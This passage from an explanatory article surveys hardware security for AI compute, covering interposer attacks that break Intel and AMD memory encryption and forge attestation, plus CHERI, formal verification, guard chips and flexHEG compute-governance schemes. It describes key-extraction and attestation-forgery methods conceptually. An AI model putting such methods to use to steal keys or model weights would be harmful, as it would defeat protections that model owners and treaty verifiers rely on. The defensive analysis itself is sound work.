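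The GPU's protected mode requires a confidential virtual machine, which all the sensitive data pass through before reaching the GPU and which controls the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises this machine undermines the GPU's protection too. They also found smaller leaks in the H100's own links. For example, the driver encrypts the content of its commands but not most of the accompanying labels, so a malicious host could track the commands and perhaps repeat or reorder them.

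### Why encrypted memory can leak

Server processors encrypt each block of memory with a method that depends only on a secret key K, the block's address a and the data D:

C = E(K, a, D)

The encrypted block C is therefore the same whenever the same data is written to the same address. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, someone watching the encrypted traffic sees only two patterns there and can tell whenever the answer changes. If they also know what the program wrote once, they can recognise that value whenever it appears there again.

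This is enough to steal a signing key. For each signature, the elliptic-curve method that Intel uses chooses a new secret number k. The signature contains two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Everyone can see r, s and h, so anyone who learns k can solve the equation for d. The software processes k a few bits at a time and uses those bits to choose an entry from a small table. The encrypted entries look different from one another, so an observer who recognises them can work out k. In the attack on Intel's newest processors, one signature was enough.

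### Three attacks on the memory bus

All three 2025 attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which the machine's operator already has.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
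| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Memory slot and host software | Memory slot and host software | Memory slot and host software |
| Method | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| What it gave the attacker | Reading and writing of SGX memory, including attestation keys | SGX attestation key | Intel key behind SGX and TDX reports; keys used by a program in an AMD virtual machine |

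Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor allows. Its developers showed a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM shows that the hardware is still exposed.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. The low cost of the equipment surprised specialists, because earlier work had put it at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used second-hand parts and outdated measuring instruments in *Poster: TEE.fail*. Published accounts of how long TEE.fail takes range from three to 15 minutes.

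On Intel machines, the team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each processor. SGX and TDX use it to certify the keys that sign their reports. An attacker who has this key can create a new signing key, certify it and use it on any computer to sign any report. A remote user who checks the report finds an unbroken chain of signatures back to Intel. The forged reports carried Intel's best rating, "UpToDate", because the key came from a genuine, fully patched processor.

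AMD's attestation keys are not in main memory, so TEE.fail did not extract them. The attack did extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a protected AMD virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not hide the encrypted data on the memory bus.

### What did the researchers show about Nvidia?

Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work outside any protected area while the remote user's checks still passed. They did this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model.

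The team presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They did not extract the GPU's identity key, read its memory through the package or forge Nvidia's signature. The report proved that a real GPU was in protected mode somewhere, but not that it was attached to the machine the user was talking to. The user relies on trustworthy software in the confidential virtual machine to confirm that, and on Intel's attestation for evidence that the software is trustworthy. Once the team could forge Intel's attestation, they could use a genuine Nvidia report from any machine.

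A forged attestation is nearly as bad for a model's owner as a compromised GPU, because the key to the weights would go to an unprotected computer.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators still need a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. They also add a gap in the customer's evidence. A provider can divide a group of linked Blackwell GPUs among several customers, each with one, two, four or eight. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers can check each GPU's protected mode but cannot yet get signed evidence of how the provider has configured the switches between GPUs, so they have to trust the provider about that configuration.

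### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. Intel did not plan to list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public register of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

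Intel had already published this exclusion in 2021. Schneier nevertheless objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Nvidia, moreover, aimed to protect against some physical attacks. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats covered, excludes only "sophisticated" ones, and says that interposers on the GPU's link or on DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". TEE.fail contradicts the claim about DDR memory, although the weakness is in Intel's and AMD's encryption, not Nvidia's.

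Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who has the machine.

At a large cloud provider, guards, cameras and biometric locks make it hard for an outsider to reach a memory slot. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that an insider would have to bring in equipment and install it on a live system without colleagues noticing. Excluding physical attacks is acceptable for a customer who worries mainly about hackers or other tenants, but Bellemare's objection that this brings back a trusted party still applies.

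**A hostile state.** A government can seize a server on its territory or order the provider to cooperate, so physical security at the data center offers little protection. It might not need to open the server. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the processor's maker knows the attestation key or the secret behind it, so a state with power over the maker could demand one of them. The Ritual engineer thinks the state would probably use national security letters, which are secret American demands for records. This overstates the letters' reach, because they cover only limited records such as billing details, but governments have other legal powers.

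When a customer rents a machine from a stranger, the exclusion of physical attacks removes most of what the customer is paying for. The owner has the server, the administrator's password and time to mount an attack. Several blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation report join. WireTap used a forged report to join the test version of one such network, Secret, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other admission checks or added them.

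An attestation report from an Intel server is weak evidence by itself for a treaty inspector, because the inspected country owns the server, can work on it for years and has a strong motive to cheat. Inspectors would also need some physical control over the server.

Guarding the building also fails to protect the attestation key if an attacker can obtain it with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the processor's built-in security controller decrypts firmware, which let them run their own code on the controller. They then read the secret from which its attestation keys are derived, which is stored in fuses. An attacker with that secret can presumably calculate the key for any firmware version, including a fully patched one. Stealing the first secret in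 an open root of trust would defeat its key derivation in much the same way. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not cover this attack, because nobody has to open the server.

### Encryption that never repeats

The most direct remedy is to include a number n that changes with every write:

C = E(K, a, n, D)

Encrypting the same data differently each time prevents someone who records the traffic from seeing when a value repeats. Nvidia already encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU this way. Intel did the same in the earlier SGX for personal computers, but stopped when it moved SGX to servers and raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

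Fresh encryption would stop WireTap and TEE.fail. To stop Battering RAM as well, the processor must detect changed data, which requires a check value for each block. Intel offers such checks on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and says they help against redirected addresses. The checks do not help against an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

An attacker could also save an old block with its valid check value and put it back later. To catch this, the processor can arrange the counters and check values in a tree and keep the top of the tree inside the chip. The tree takes up more space and has more levels as the memory grows. If each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value, they take up a quarter as much space as the data. With eight branches at each level, a tree for 512 megabytes has 8 levels and one for a terabyte has 12. The processor may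 have to read several of these levels to verify one block, which slows every program that uses a lot of memory.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot add fresh encryption to existing processors. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. In the meantime, programmers can combine each 64 bits of secret data with a 64-bit counter before the processor encrypts them. This doubles the data's memory use, so it suits a few keys better than a large model.

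Even perfect encryption of the data would not hide which memory addresses a program accesses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an observer can learn secrets from the order of those accesses.

### Memory in the package, and boxes that detect opening

An interposer needs a slot or an exposed wire, and an AI accelerator's high-bandwidth memory has neither because it sits inside the same package as the GPU. Data in this memory are unencrypted while the GPU works, but to read them an attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine connections, with a high risk of destroying the chip. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia counts this among the sophisticated attacks it excludes from its threat model.

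Main processors could use the same kind of memory, but it is expensive and has much less capacity. Each H100 in Gu and colleagues' server has 80 gigabytes, while a server's main memory can exceed a terabyte. Alternatively, the model's owner could encrypt the weights directly to the GPU, so that they never appear in the main processor's memory. In Nvidia's current design, the confidential virtual machine handles the weights first.

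A tamper-detecting enclosure could protect the whole server. Banks already keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, small boxes that erase the keys when someone opens them. A similar box around an AI server would have to let out far more heat, and staff could no longer replace a faulty memory module without erasing the keys and setting up the machine again. The customer would also have to trust whoever installed the sensors.

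### Proof of where a machine is

The cheapest remedy is to accept reports only from processors that a trusted organisation says it controls. The organisation records each processor's unique number and signs a certificate for it. A remote user then compares that number with the one in the attestation report. A key stolen from a server outside the organisation's control is tied to that server's number, so it fails the check.

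| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's POE | The machine's owner | Intel | Tied to Intel's attestation software |
| DCEA | Cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual one | Several | 300 to 550 milliseconds per report, and the security chip's own flaws |
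| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Several | Physical witnesses or other costly checks, and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD, Arm | Prototype; about 5 milliseconds per check |

The comparison comes mainly from Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor and so has a stake in it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) first proposed DCEA and is separate from the alliance of the same name. Intel's POE was unavailable when the Ritual engineer wrote, but Sakurai reported in September 2026 that Intel now ships it.

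The large cloud companies differ in what they will vouch for. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Microsoft's Azure vouches for its confidential virtual machines, but customers cannot verify the Microsoft software that runs beneath them. Google did not vouch for its ordinary confidential virtual machines when the post was written, although it was working on this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not cover a GPU's location, so it cannot make up for what the cloud companies leave out.

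A certificate shows who claims to control a machine but doesn't prove that nobody has opened it. Someone who intercepts a new server during delivery could extract its key within minutes, remove the interposer and send the server on. The cloud provider would then vouch for a processor whose key a stranger holds. Sakurai excludes this attack from TEE Anchor's guarantee and suggests resetting the processor's attestation data when the server arrives. With POE, a reset also changes the number that the certificate covers, so reports signed with the old key no longer match. TEE Anchor does not yet have a number that can be reset this way.

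## Can flaws be ruled out before a chip is made?

Attestation can identify a machine's processor and firmware, but both may contain unnoticed mistakes. Before manufacture, engineers can reduce this risk by designing the processor so that common programming errors do less harm and by proving mathematically that its circuit follows its specification.

### How CHERI turns a pointer into a capability

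Programs find their data with pointers. An ordinary pointer holds only the data's address in memory, so the processor has no record of where the data end or what the program may do with them. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) cites industry estimates that memory errors cause about 70 per cent of critical security bugs.

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) extends instruction sets such as Arm and RISC-V to prevent many of these errors. According to Watson (2024), the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing it in 2010 with support from DARPA, the American military research agency. CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains:

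- an address;
- bounds, which mark the start and end of the memory the program may reach through this pointer;
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running code;
- a validity tag, a hidden bit that ordinary instructions cannot set.

On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits plus the tag, according to *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026). A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can never have wider bounds or more permissions. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and the program can't use the result as a pointer.

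CHERI compresses the bounds because storing them as two full addresses would take up too much space. CHERIoT, a version for small 32-bit devices, stores two 9-bit numbers and an exponent E, and the bounds must be multiples of 2^E. A region of up to 511 bytes can have exact bounds, but a one-megabyte region has to start and end at multiples of 4,096 bytes.

Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name, at addresses 1000 to 1015. The byte at 1016 is a separate variable that is zero for ordinary users and nonzero for administrators. The program copies the name without checking its length, and an attacker types 17 characters.

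An ordinary processor writes the first 16 characters into the buffer and the last one to address 1016. The variable is no longer zero, so the program now treats the attacker as an administrator. On a CHERI processor, the pointer to the buffer has the bounds 1000 and 1016. Before writing w bytes at address a, the processor checks that

base ≤ a and a + w ≤ top

For the last character, a + w is 1017, which is above 1016. The processor blocks the write and raises an exception, which normally stops the program.

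The mistake is still in the program, so the attacker can still use it to crash the program, but can no longer use it to become an administrator. But CHERI compilers normally set bounds around a whole record, so an overflow from one field into the next goes unnoticed unless the programmer asks for tighter bounds. Bounds also don't help when a program keeps using a pointer to memory it has freed, so CHERI systems revoke the old capabilities.

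### How many flaws would CHERI stop?

In a 2020 study, Microsoft engineers reviewed the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019 and judged that CHERI would have automatically stopped 31 per cent of them, and up to 67 per cent with its advanced features. Gao and Melham quote the study in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*. If memory errors make up 70 per cent of all flaws, CHERI would stop between 22 and 47 per cent of the total.

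CHERIoT (2026) made a similar count for a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. By the project's own count, recompiling a program for CHERIoT stops six of them, and the system's software design stops five more. Eight rarely occur on small devices. CHERIoT does not stop the other six, most of which are failures to check who is allowed to do what.

CHERI also does nothing about stolen passwords, and it cannot protect a program from a trojan in the processor, because the trojan could set the validity tag itself.

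### What does it cost?

Sun and colleagues measured the cost in speed on Morello, a research chip that Arm built to test CHERI. They compared 20 programs with and without capabilities in place of pointers. The extra running time ranged from nothing to 166 per cent, and depended heavily on how much each program used pointers:

| Program | Extra running time | Share of memory reads that fetch a capability |
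|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | −1.3% | 0.1% |
| Language model producing text | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| SQLite database | 61% | 50% |
| XML processing | 104% | 81% |
| QuickJS, which runs JavaScript | 166% | 57% |

A language model mostly reads weights, which are plain numbers, so wider pointers hardly slow it down. But the test ran on Morello's general-purpose cores and does not directly measure GPU performance. Program files grew by about 5 per cent, and QuickJS's memory use by 36 per cent.

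Some of the slowdown comes from Morello itself, because Arm adapted an existing core with few changes. CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial measured performance results on Morello and ABI variations* reports an average slowdown of 15 per cent on a standard set of programs, which two design changes reduced to 5.7 per cent. CHERI's developers estimate 1.8 to 3 per cent for a fully optimised processor, but nobody has built one to check. In measurements reported in Woodruff's *CVA6 CHERI Performance* (2026), CVA6, an open 64-bit RISC-V core, completes 1.02 instructions per clock cycle with CHERI and 1.09 without.

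The added area is proportionally largest for very small cores. According to *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026), the Ibex core takes up the area of 57,000 simple gates, or 90,000 with CHERIoT. But Ibex with RISC-V's ordinary memory protection already needs 81,000, so a designer who wanted some protection anyway would need only 11 per cent more area for CHERIoT. Even the full 33,000 extra gates would be a tiny part of a server chip.

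Most existing software needs few changes. LWN reports that developers had to change only 0.02 per cent of the code of KDE, a large desktop system, to make it run on Morello. Operating-system kernels and programs that generate code as they run need more work.

### From Morello to COSMIC

Arm shipped its Morello boards in 2022 for researchers, not as a commercial product. Microsoft announced CHERIoT the same year and later published its core, a modified Ibex. SCI Semiconductor is the first company to make commercial chips with this core, and its ICENI microcontrollers were due on the market in 2025, according to lowRISC (2025). In November 2025, the first chips were still on their way back from the factory, and SCI planned mass production for 2026 (CHERIoT, 2025). Microcontrollers like these could replace some of the small helper chips in an AI server, but not its main processor.

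lowRISC (2025) runs a more ambitious project, COSMIC, with the Cambridge spin-out Capabilities Limited and funding from the British government. The project aims to produce, by March 2028, an open design for a secure enclave, a separate area of a larger chip that protects keys and other secrets even if an attacker controls the main operating system. The design combines parts of OpenTitan with a CHERI version of CVA6, which can run Linux. lowRISC published a first version in March 2026. A later release, described in lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI*, starts Linux on a programmable chip.

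### DARPA's bug hunt

DARPA also funded other protected processors through SSITH, a programme launched in 2017 for hardware that blocks whole classes of software attack. CHERI was one of the designs. From July to October 2020, DARPA invited outside researchers to attack the processors, which ran on programmable chips in the cloud. More than 580 people took part, spending over 13,000 hours in total.

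They found ten valid vulnerabilities. DARPA rated seven of them critical and said most of those seven arose from interactions between the hardware, the firmware and the operating system. Nobody broke Morpheus, the University of Michigan's entry, which keeps re-encrypting the addresses a program uses so that an attacker's knowledge quickly goes out of date. This is good evidence that the protections make attacks harder, but three months of failed attacks cannot show that a processor has no flaws.

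### What does it mean to prove that a processor is correct?

CHERI's protection depends on the circuit that checks capabilities. A design mistake like T-Head's GhostWrite flaw could let an instruction skip the bounds check. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a circuit has no such mistakes when measured against a precise specification.

Take an instruction that adds registers x1 and x2 and puts the result in x3. The specification requires that afterwards

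x3 = (x1 + x2) mod 2^32

and that no other data register changes. There are 2^64 possible pairs of 32-bit inputs, far too many to test one by one. A verification tool instead treats x1 and x2 as unknowns and asks a solver whether any pair makes the circuit's answer differ from the specification's. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, the adder is correct for every input.

A whole processor is harder, because it works on several instructions at once. The value of x1 may still be on its way from memory when the addition begins, and the circuit has to wait for it. The tool therefore has to prove that a property P holds in every state the processor can ever reach. A common method is k-induction, which has two parts:

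1. P holds for the first k clock cycles after the processor starts.
2. Whenever P has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

The second part is difficult because it covers every imaginable state, including those the processor never reaches. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 each cycle and returns to 0 after 6. An engineer wants to prove with k = 1 that it never reaches 5. The proof fails because 3 would lead to 5, even though the counter never reaches 3. The engineer adds a lemma that the counter is always even, which the tool can prove easily. This rules out 3, and the original proof succeeds. A processor needs many such lemmas, and finding them takes a lot of expert work.

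### Which RISC-V cores have engineers proved?

Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the most complete proof of a CHERI core in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*. They automatically translated the instruction set's specification into a form the verification tool could run alongside the core. They then proved that the core always sends memory the same sequence of requests as the specification, if both start in the same state.

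The work revealed about 30 bugs, four of which let a program gain more access than its capabilities allowed. One was in the bounds check, which compared the address with t − w, where t is the upper bound and w the number of bytes accessed. If t was 0 and w was 4, the subtraction wrapped round to 2^32 − 4, so almost every address passed. Another bug, which ordinary tests could easily miss, appeared only if a program jumped outside its bounds and an interrupt arrived before memory had responded.

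The design was still at an early stage, so ordinary testing would later have found some of the bugs. But the team also proved the standard version of Ibex, which engineers had already tested extensively, and found a bug in its memory protection.

| Core | Progress | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI-Flute, 64-bit | CHERI instructions proved in 2021 | Cases where an instruction fails |
| Ibex, 32-bit | Nearly all instructions proved by 2025 | Multiplication, division, debugging mode |
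| CHERIoT-Ibex, 32-bit | Nearly all instructions proved by 2025 | Multiplication, division, debugging mode |
| CVA6-CHERI, 64-bit | Register results for arithmetic, jumps and capability changes proved by March 2026 | Memory, exceptions, control registers |

CVA6-CHERI is the core for COSMIC. Ploix and van der Maas (2026) report in *COSMIC verification* that the unfinished proof has already revealed five bugs. OX-FV, a hardware verification group at Oxford, has also been working on the missing multiplication and division proofs.

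Larger commercial processors have been verified less completely. Arm has used a similar method on eight of its processors, but Ploix and colleagues note that those proofs covered only a limited number of clock cycles and left out exceptions and the memory management unit. Such checks can find many bugs, but they do not show that none remain.

### What lies outside the proof

A proof shows only that the circuit follows the specification, so a chip can be proved correct and still contain a mistake from the specification. Researchers have partly addressed this for CHERI with a separate machine-checked proof that the architecture has specific security properties, as Light Blue Touchpaper describes. But Ploix and colleagues had to modify the CHERIoT specification, for example to remove unused features, and they acknowledge that their result applies to the modified version.

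The proof also assumes that memory responds within ten clock cycles and that any valid capability arriving from memory is well formed. A faulty device with direct access to memory could break the second assumption. On an AI server, such devices could include the kind of helper processor that Eclypsium's researchers used to change a model's weights.

Side channels are another gap, because the specification defines what an instruction does but not how long it takes. A separate method, VeriCHERI, checks security goals directly on the RTL instead of comparing the core with its instruction set. It uncovered a timing attack on CHERIoT-Ibex that could, in principle, reveal a little information about any word in memory. Mueller (2026) argues in *Verifying Secure Memory Compartmentalization in CHERI Processors at the RTL* that checking security goals directly can expose weaknesses that other proofs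 miss and makes the proofs easier to scale.

Users have to trust the verification software too. Ploix and colleagues used Jasper, a closed product from Cadence. They published their own verification code and hope others can eventually run it with non-commercial tools.

The main advantage of a proof against supply-chain risk is that it covers rare inputs as thoroughly as common ones. A trojan in the RTL that gives a program extra privileges when triggered by one secret 64-bit number would violate the specification, so a complete proof would expose it. A proof could still miss a trojan that only leaks secrets through timing or power use, or one in a part of the design that the proof doesn't cover.

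The proof doesn't cover changes made after the RTL stage. Dorschel and colleagues subverted Ibex, one of the most thoroughly proved cores, by altering only its layout. A manufacturer that starts from proved RTL still needs to compare the netlist and layout with it, and somebody has to inspect the silicon.

### Can AI find flaws or write the proofs?

Language models can already do much of the routine work of security verification, but published tests provide little evidence of how reliably they find real flaws. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and reports a trial of an automated workflow on NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design. The trial covered only the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator.

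The workflow found that this module does not check whether the sender has permission. It generated tests that sent 31 requests and flagged 30 as security violations. The remaining request went to an unused address. All 30 violations come from the same missing check, which may not be a flaw if another part of the chip filters the requests first. The result is a useful warning for designers who plan to use NVDLA, but it doesn't measure how often the workflow raises false alarms.

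*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that can look for backdoors in RTL. It searches a library of about 28,000 papers and other documents, and runs open tools such as Yosys. In the main demonstration, a user uploaded a small part of an AES encryption circuit with a planted trojan that leaks the key after three particular bytes arrive in order. The chatbot found seven storage cells that the circuit should not need, wrote a test that set off the trojan, and used a formal verification tool to confirm the leak.

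This was a much easier task than finding a real backdoor. One of the extra registers was called "trojan_armed", a label no attacker would use. The trigger was only 24 bits long, so random inputs would find it about a trillion times faster than a 64-bit one. Saha and colleagues tested the backdoor search on a single module and reported no false-alarm rate. VeriChat's headline score of 87.73 per cent is the share of correct factual claims in its answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not a detection rate. The chatbot used GPT-4o and GPT-5, so newer models may well do better.

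A fair test would need many designs, some clean and some with trojans the model had never seen, all with harmless names. The false-alarm rate matters because trojans are rare. If one module in 1,000 contained a trojan, a tool that caught every trojan but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean modules would give about 50 false warnings in every 51.

AI looks more promising for writing proofs, because the verification tool checks the result. If a model suggests a false lemma, the tool fails to prove it and the engineer loses only some time. Ploix and colleagues found nearly all their lemmas by hand and are looking at ways to automate the search. A model can do more harm when it writes the property to be proved. VeriChat's first two attempts at this were unsuitable, and its third isolated the leak. The two failures were visible, but a property that is too weak can pass and give false confidence,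 so an expert still has to check that it matches what the designer intends.

Formal proof will matter more as AI designs more hardware. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used AI to generate a simple 32-bit RISC-V processor in about five hours from examples of inputs and outputs. It ran Linux, and they reported near-perfect accuracy in tests. But tests can miss a rare error in an AI-generated circuit, just as they can miss a trojan, and a person would find the circuit hard to review. A formal tool can check it against the same specification it would use for a human-designed processor.

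## What can be assured about an accelerator that nobody can inspect?

The largest AI accelerators have closed designs, and one electron microscope would need years to image a whole die. Users can still limit the harm a malicious chip could do by controlling what enters and leaves it, checking its answers, or choosing who makes it. Each method protects against different attacks. For example, checking answers may do nothing to stop a chip from leaking a key.

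| Method | Extra cost | What the user has to trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open guard chip | Encryption equal to about 3% of an H100's computing power, plus a sealed enclosure | The guard and the enclosure | Wrong answers; secrets hidden in permitted traffic |
| Recomputing 1% of steps on a rival's chip | About 1% more computing, plus storage | The rival's chip and the record of each step | A single altered step; leaks |
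| Cryptographic proof | Thousands of times the original work in a 2024 system | The mathematics and the checking program | Leaks |
| Trusted foundry | Billions of dollars | The foundry and the government that vets it | Trojans already in the design |

### A guard on the way out

A guard chip is a small open processor on the path between an accelerator and the network. It can block traffic to unapproved destinations and encrypt all other traffic with keys that the accelerator cannot access. Outsiders then need to inspect the guard, which is far smaller than the accelerator and contains no trade secrets.

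The main computing cost is encryption. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that it takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Encrypting all the NVLink traffic would therefore take work equal to

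900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

of the chip's capacity. The slower PCIe link, which leads to the wider network, would need only about 0.5 per cent.

Network cards are a convenient place for a guard because they already contain fast encryption circuits and a data centre can replace them without redesigning the accelerator. But GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card, so the enclosure would have to cover the whole server.

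A guard cannot check whether an answer is right, and it can miss a secret hidden in legitimate traffic. For example, a malicious accelerator could slightly change the wording or timing of each answer to signal one bit to a customer who knows the code. It would need 256 answers to leak a 256-bit encryption key, but 16 trillion to leak two terabytes of weights. A guard is therefore much better at preventing the theft of a model than of a key, so the most valuable keys should stay in the guard itself.

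### Checking one step in a hundred

To catch wrong answers, a user can repeat some of the work on another company's accelerator and compare the results. Suppose the checker selects each step of a computation with a probability of 1 per cent, and the cheat alters k steps without knowing which ones the checker will select. As with sampling a shipment of chips, the chance of catching at least one altered step is

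1 − 0.99^k

| Altered steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

The length of the computation doesn't affect the chance of catching a cheat. Someone who alters 300 steps will probably be caught whether the run has ten thousand steps or ten million, but someone who alters only one step will probably escape.

Checking a chip by repeating a random sample of its steps has a serious weakness in training, where each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If the chip corrupts the weights once, every later step can be calculated correctly from the corrupted weights and so pass the check. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single altered step, the checker would have to repeat 95 per cent of the run.

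The chip must also be unable to alter its record of the computation after the checker picks a step. Petrie and Aarne describe an earlier proposal in which secure hardware takes snapshots of memory at random times and stores their hashes. The developer later hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that produced each one from the last. An auditor can confirm that the snapshots match the hashes and repeat the computation from one snapshot to the next, but this reveals the model to the auditor.

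Rounding makes the comparison harder. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Accelerators from different makers add numbers in different orders, so chips that work correctly can produce slightly different results. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and someone tampering with the results could try to keep each change within that tolerance.

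Checking an accelerator's results on a rival company's chip protects against a trojan in one company's design. It protects less against a corrupt foundry, because TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators. Even so, the foundry would have to make two very different chips produce the same wrong answer to avoid detection.

A guard could instead check a little of every step. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guard powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It would almost certainly detect an error that affected a whole step, but would have only about a 1 in 192 chance of catching a single error in one unit.

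### Proofs that an answer is right

Some calculations are much easier to check than to do. Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and in 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for the result. To check whether C = A × B, the checker picks a random column of 0s and 1s, r, and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, it fails the test at least half the time. After 20 tests with different random columns, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the 20 tests take less than 1 per cent as much computation as the multiplication.

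The checker has to read all three matrices, which take up about 400 megabytes at 16 bits per number. An H100 can do the multiplication in about 1.1 milliseconds, so checking every multiplication would mean reading about 360 gigabytes a second, but the PCIe link carries 128. Rounding is also a problem, because the test works perfectly only with exact arithmetic.

A machine can run a whole program and produce a short cryptographic proof that it did so correctly, which anyone can check without repeating the work. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the model's weights from the checker. But these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 zkLLM, a system from the University of Waterloo, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights. A GPU can run the same pass in well under a second. Newer systems may be faster, but a method this slow is better suited to checking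 an occasional important answer than months of training.

Such a proof lets users trust the result without trusting the accelerator, because a trojan that changed the result could not produce a valid proof. But the machine that produces the proof still handles the secret data, and the proof doesn't show whether the machine also sent that data elsewhere.

### Choosing the factory

A government can also try to make the manufacturer more trustworthy by vetting its staff and guarding its plant. The US Department of Defense has done this since the early 2000s, at first with IBM. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip plants in 2015 and stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, so this arrangement never covered the processes that leading accelerators need. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence.

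Building a foundry at home does not by itself make it trusted. American inspectors and courts can reach TSMC's factory in Arizona, but its customers still have to trust TSMC and whoever designed the chip. A domestic foundry also reassures only its own country. A Chinese buyer may see a plant under close American supervision as more dangerous than an ordinary commercial one.

### flexHEG, a guard that reports on the owner

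The guard described so far protects a user from the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would use a similar guard to let outsiders check what the owner does with the chip. The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the idea, and the British government's research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) want to let rival states prove that they are keeping an agreement without showing each other their models.

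The design has four main elements:

- **Guarantee processor:** a small general-purpose processor that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules and signs the result.
- **Interlock:** a position on the accelerator's data path, so that the guarantee processor sees the data going in and out and can stop them.
- **Secure enclosure:** a sealed case around both chips that shows when someone has opened it. A stronger version also erases the keys or destroys the accelerator.
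- **Open design:** published source code and circuits, which each side can compare with scans of randomly chosen chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two further protections against a corrupt manufacturer. A flexHEG device could contain three guarantee processors from different makers and follow the majority when they disagree. It could also use programmable chips. Their regular structure is easier to inspect, and their circuits can be rearranged so that someone planting a trojan cannot predict which part of the chip to target.

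### Counting a model's operations

The most detailed example in the flexHEG study counts the operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its capability that European law already uses. A developer could cheat by splitting one large training run into several that look separate. The interlocks would therefore keep track of all the work that could have influenced each piece of data:

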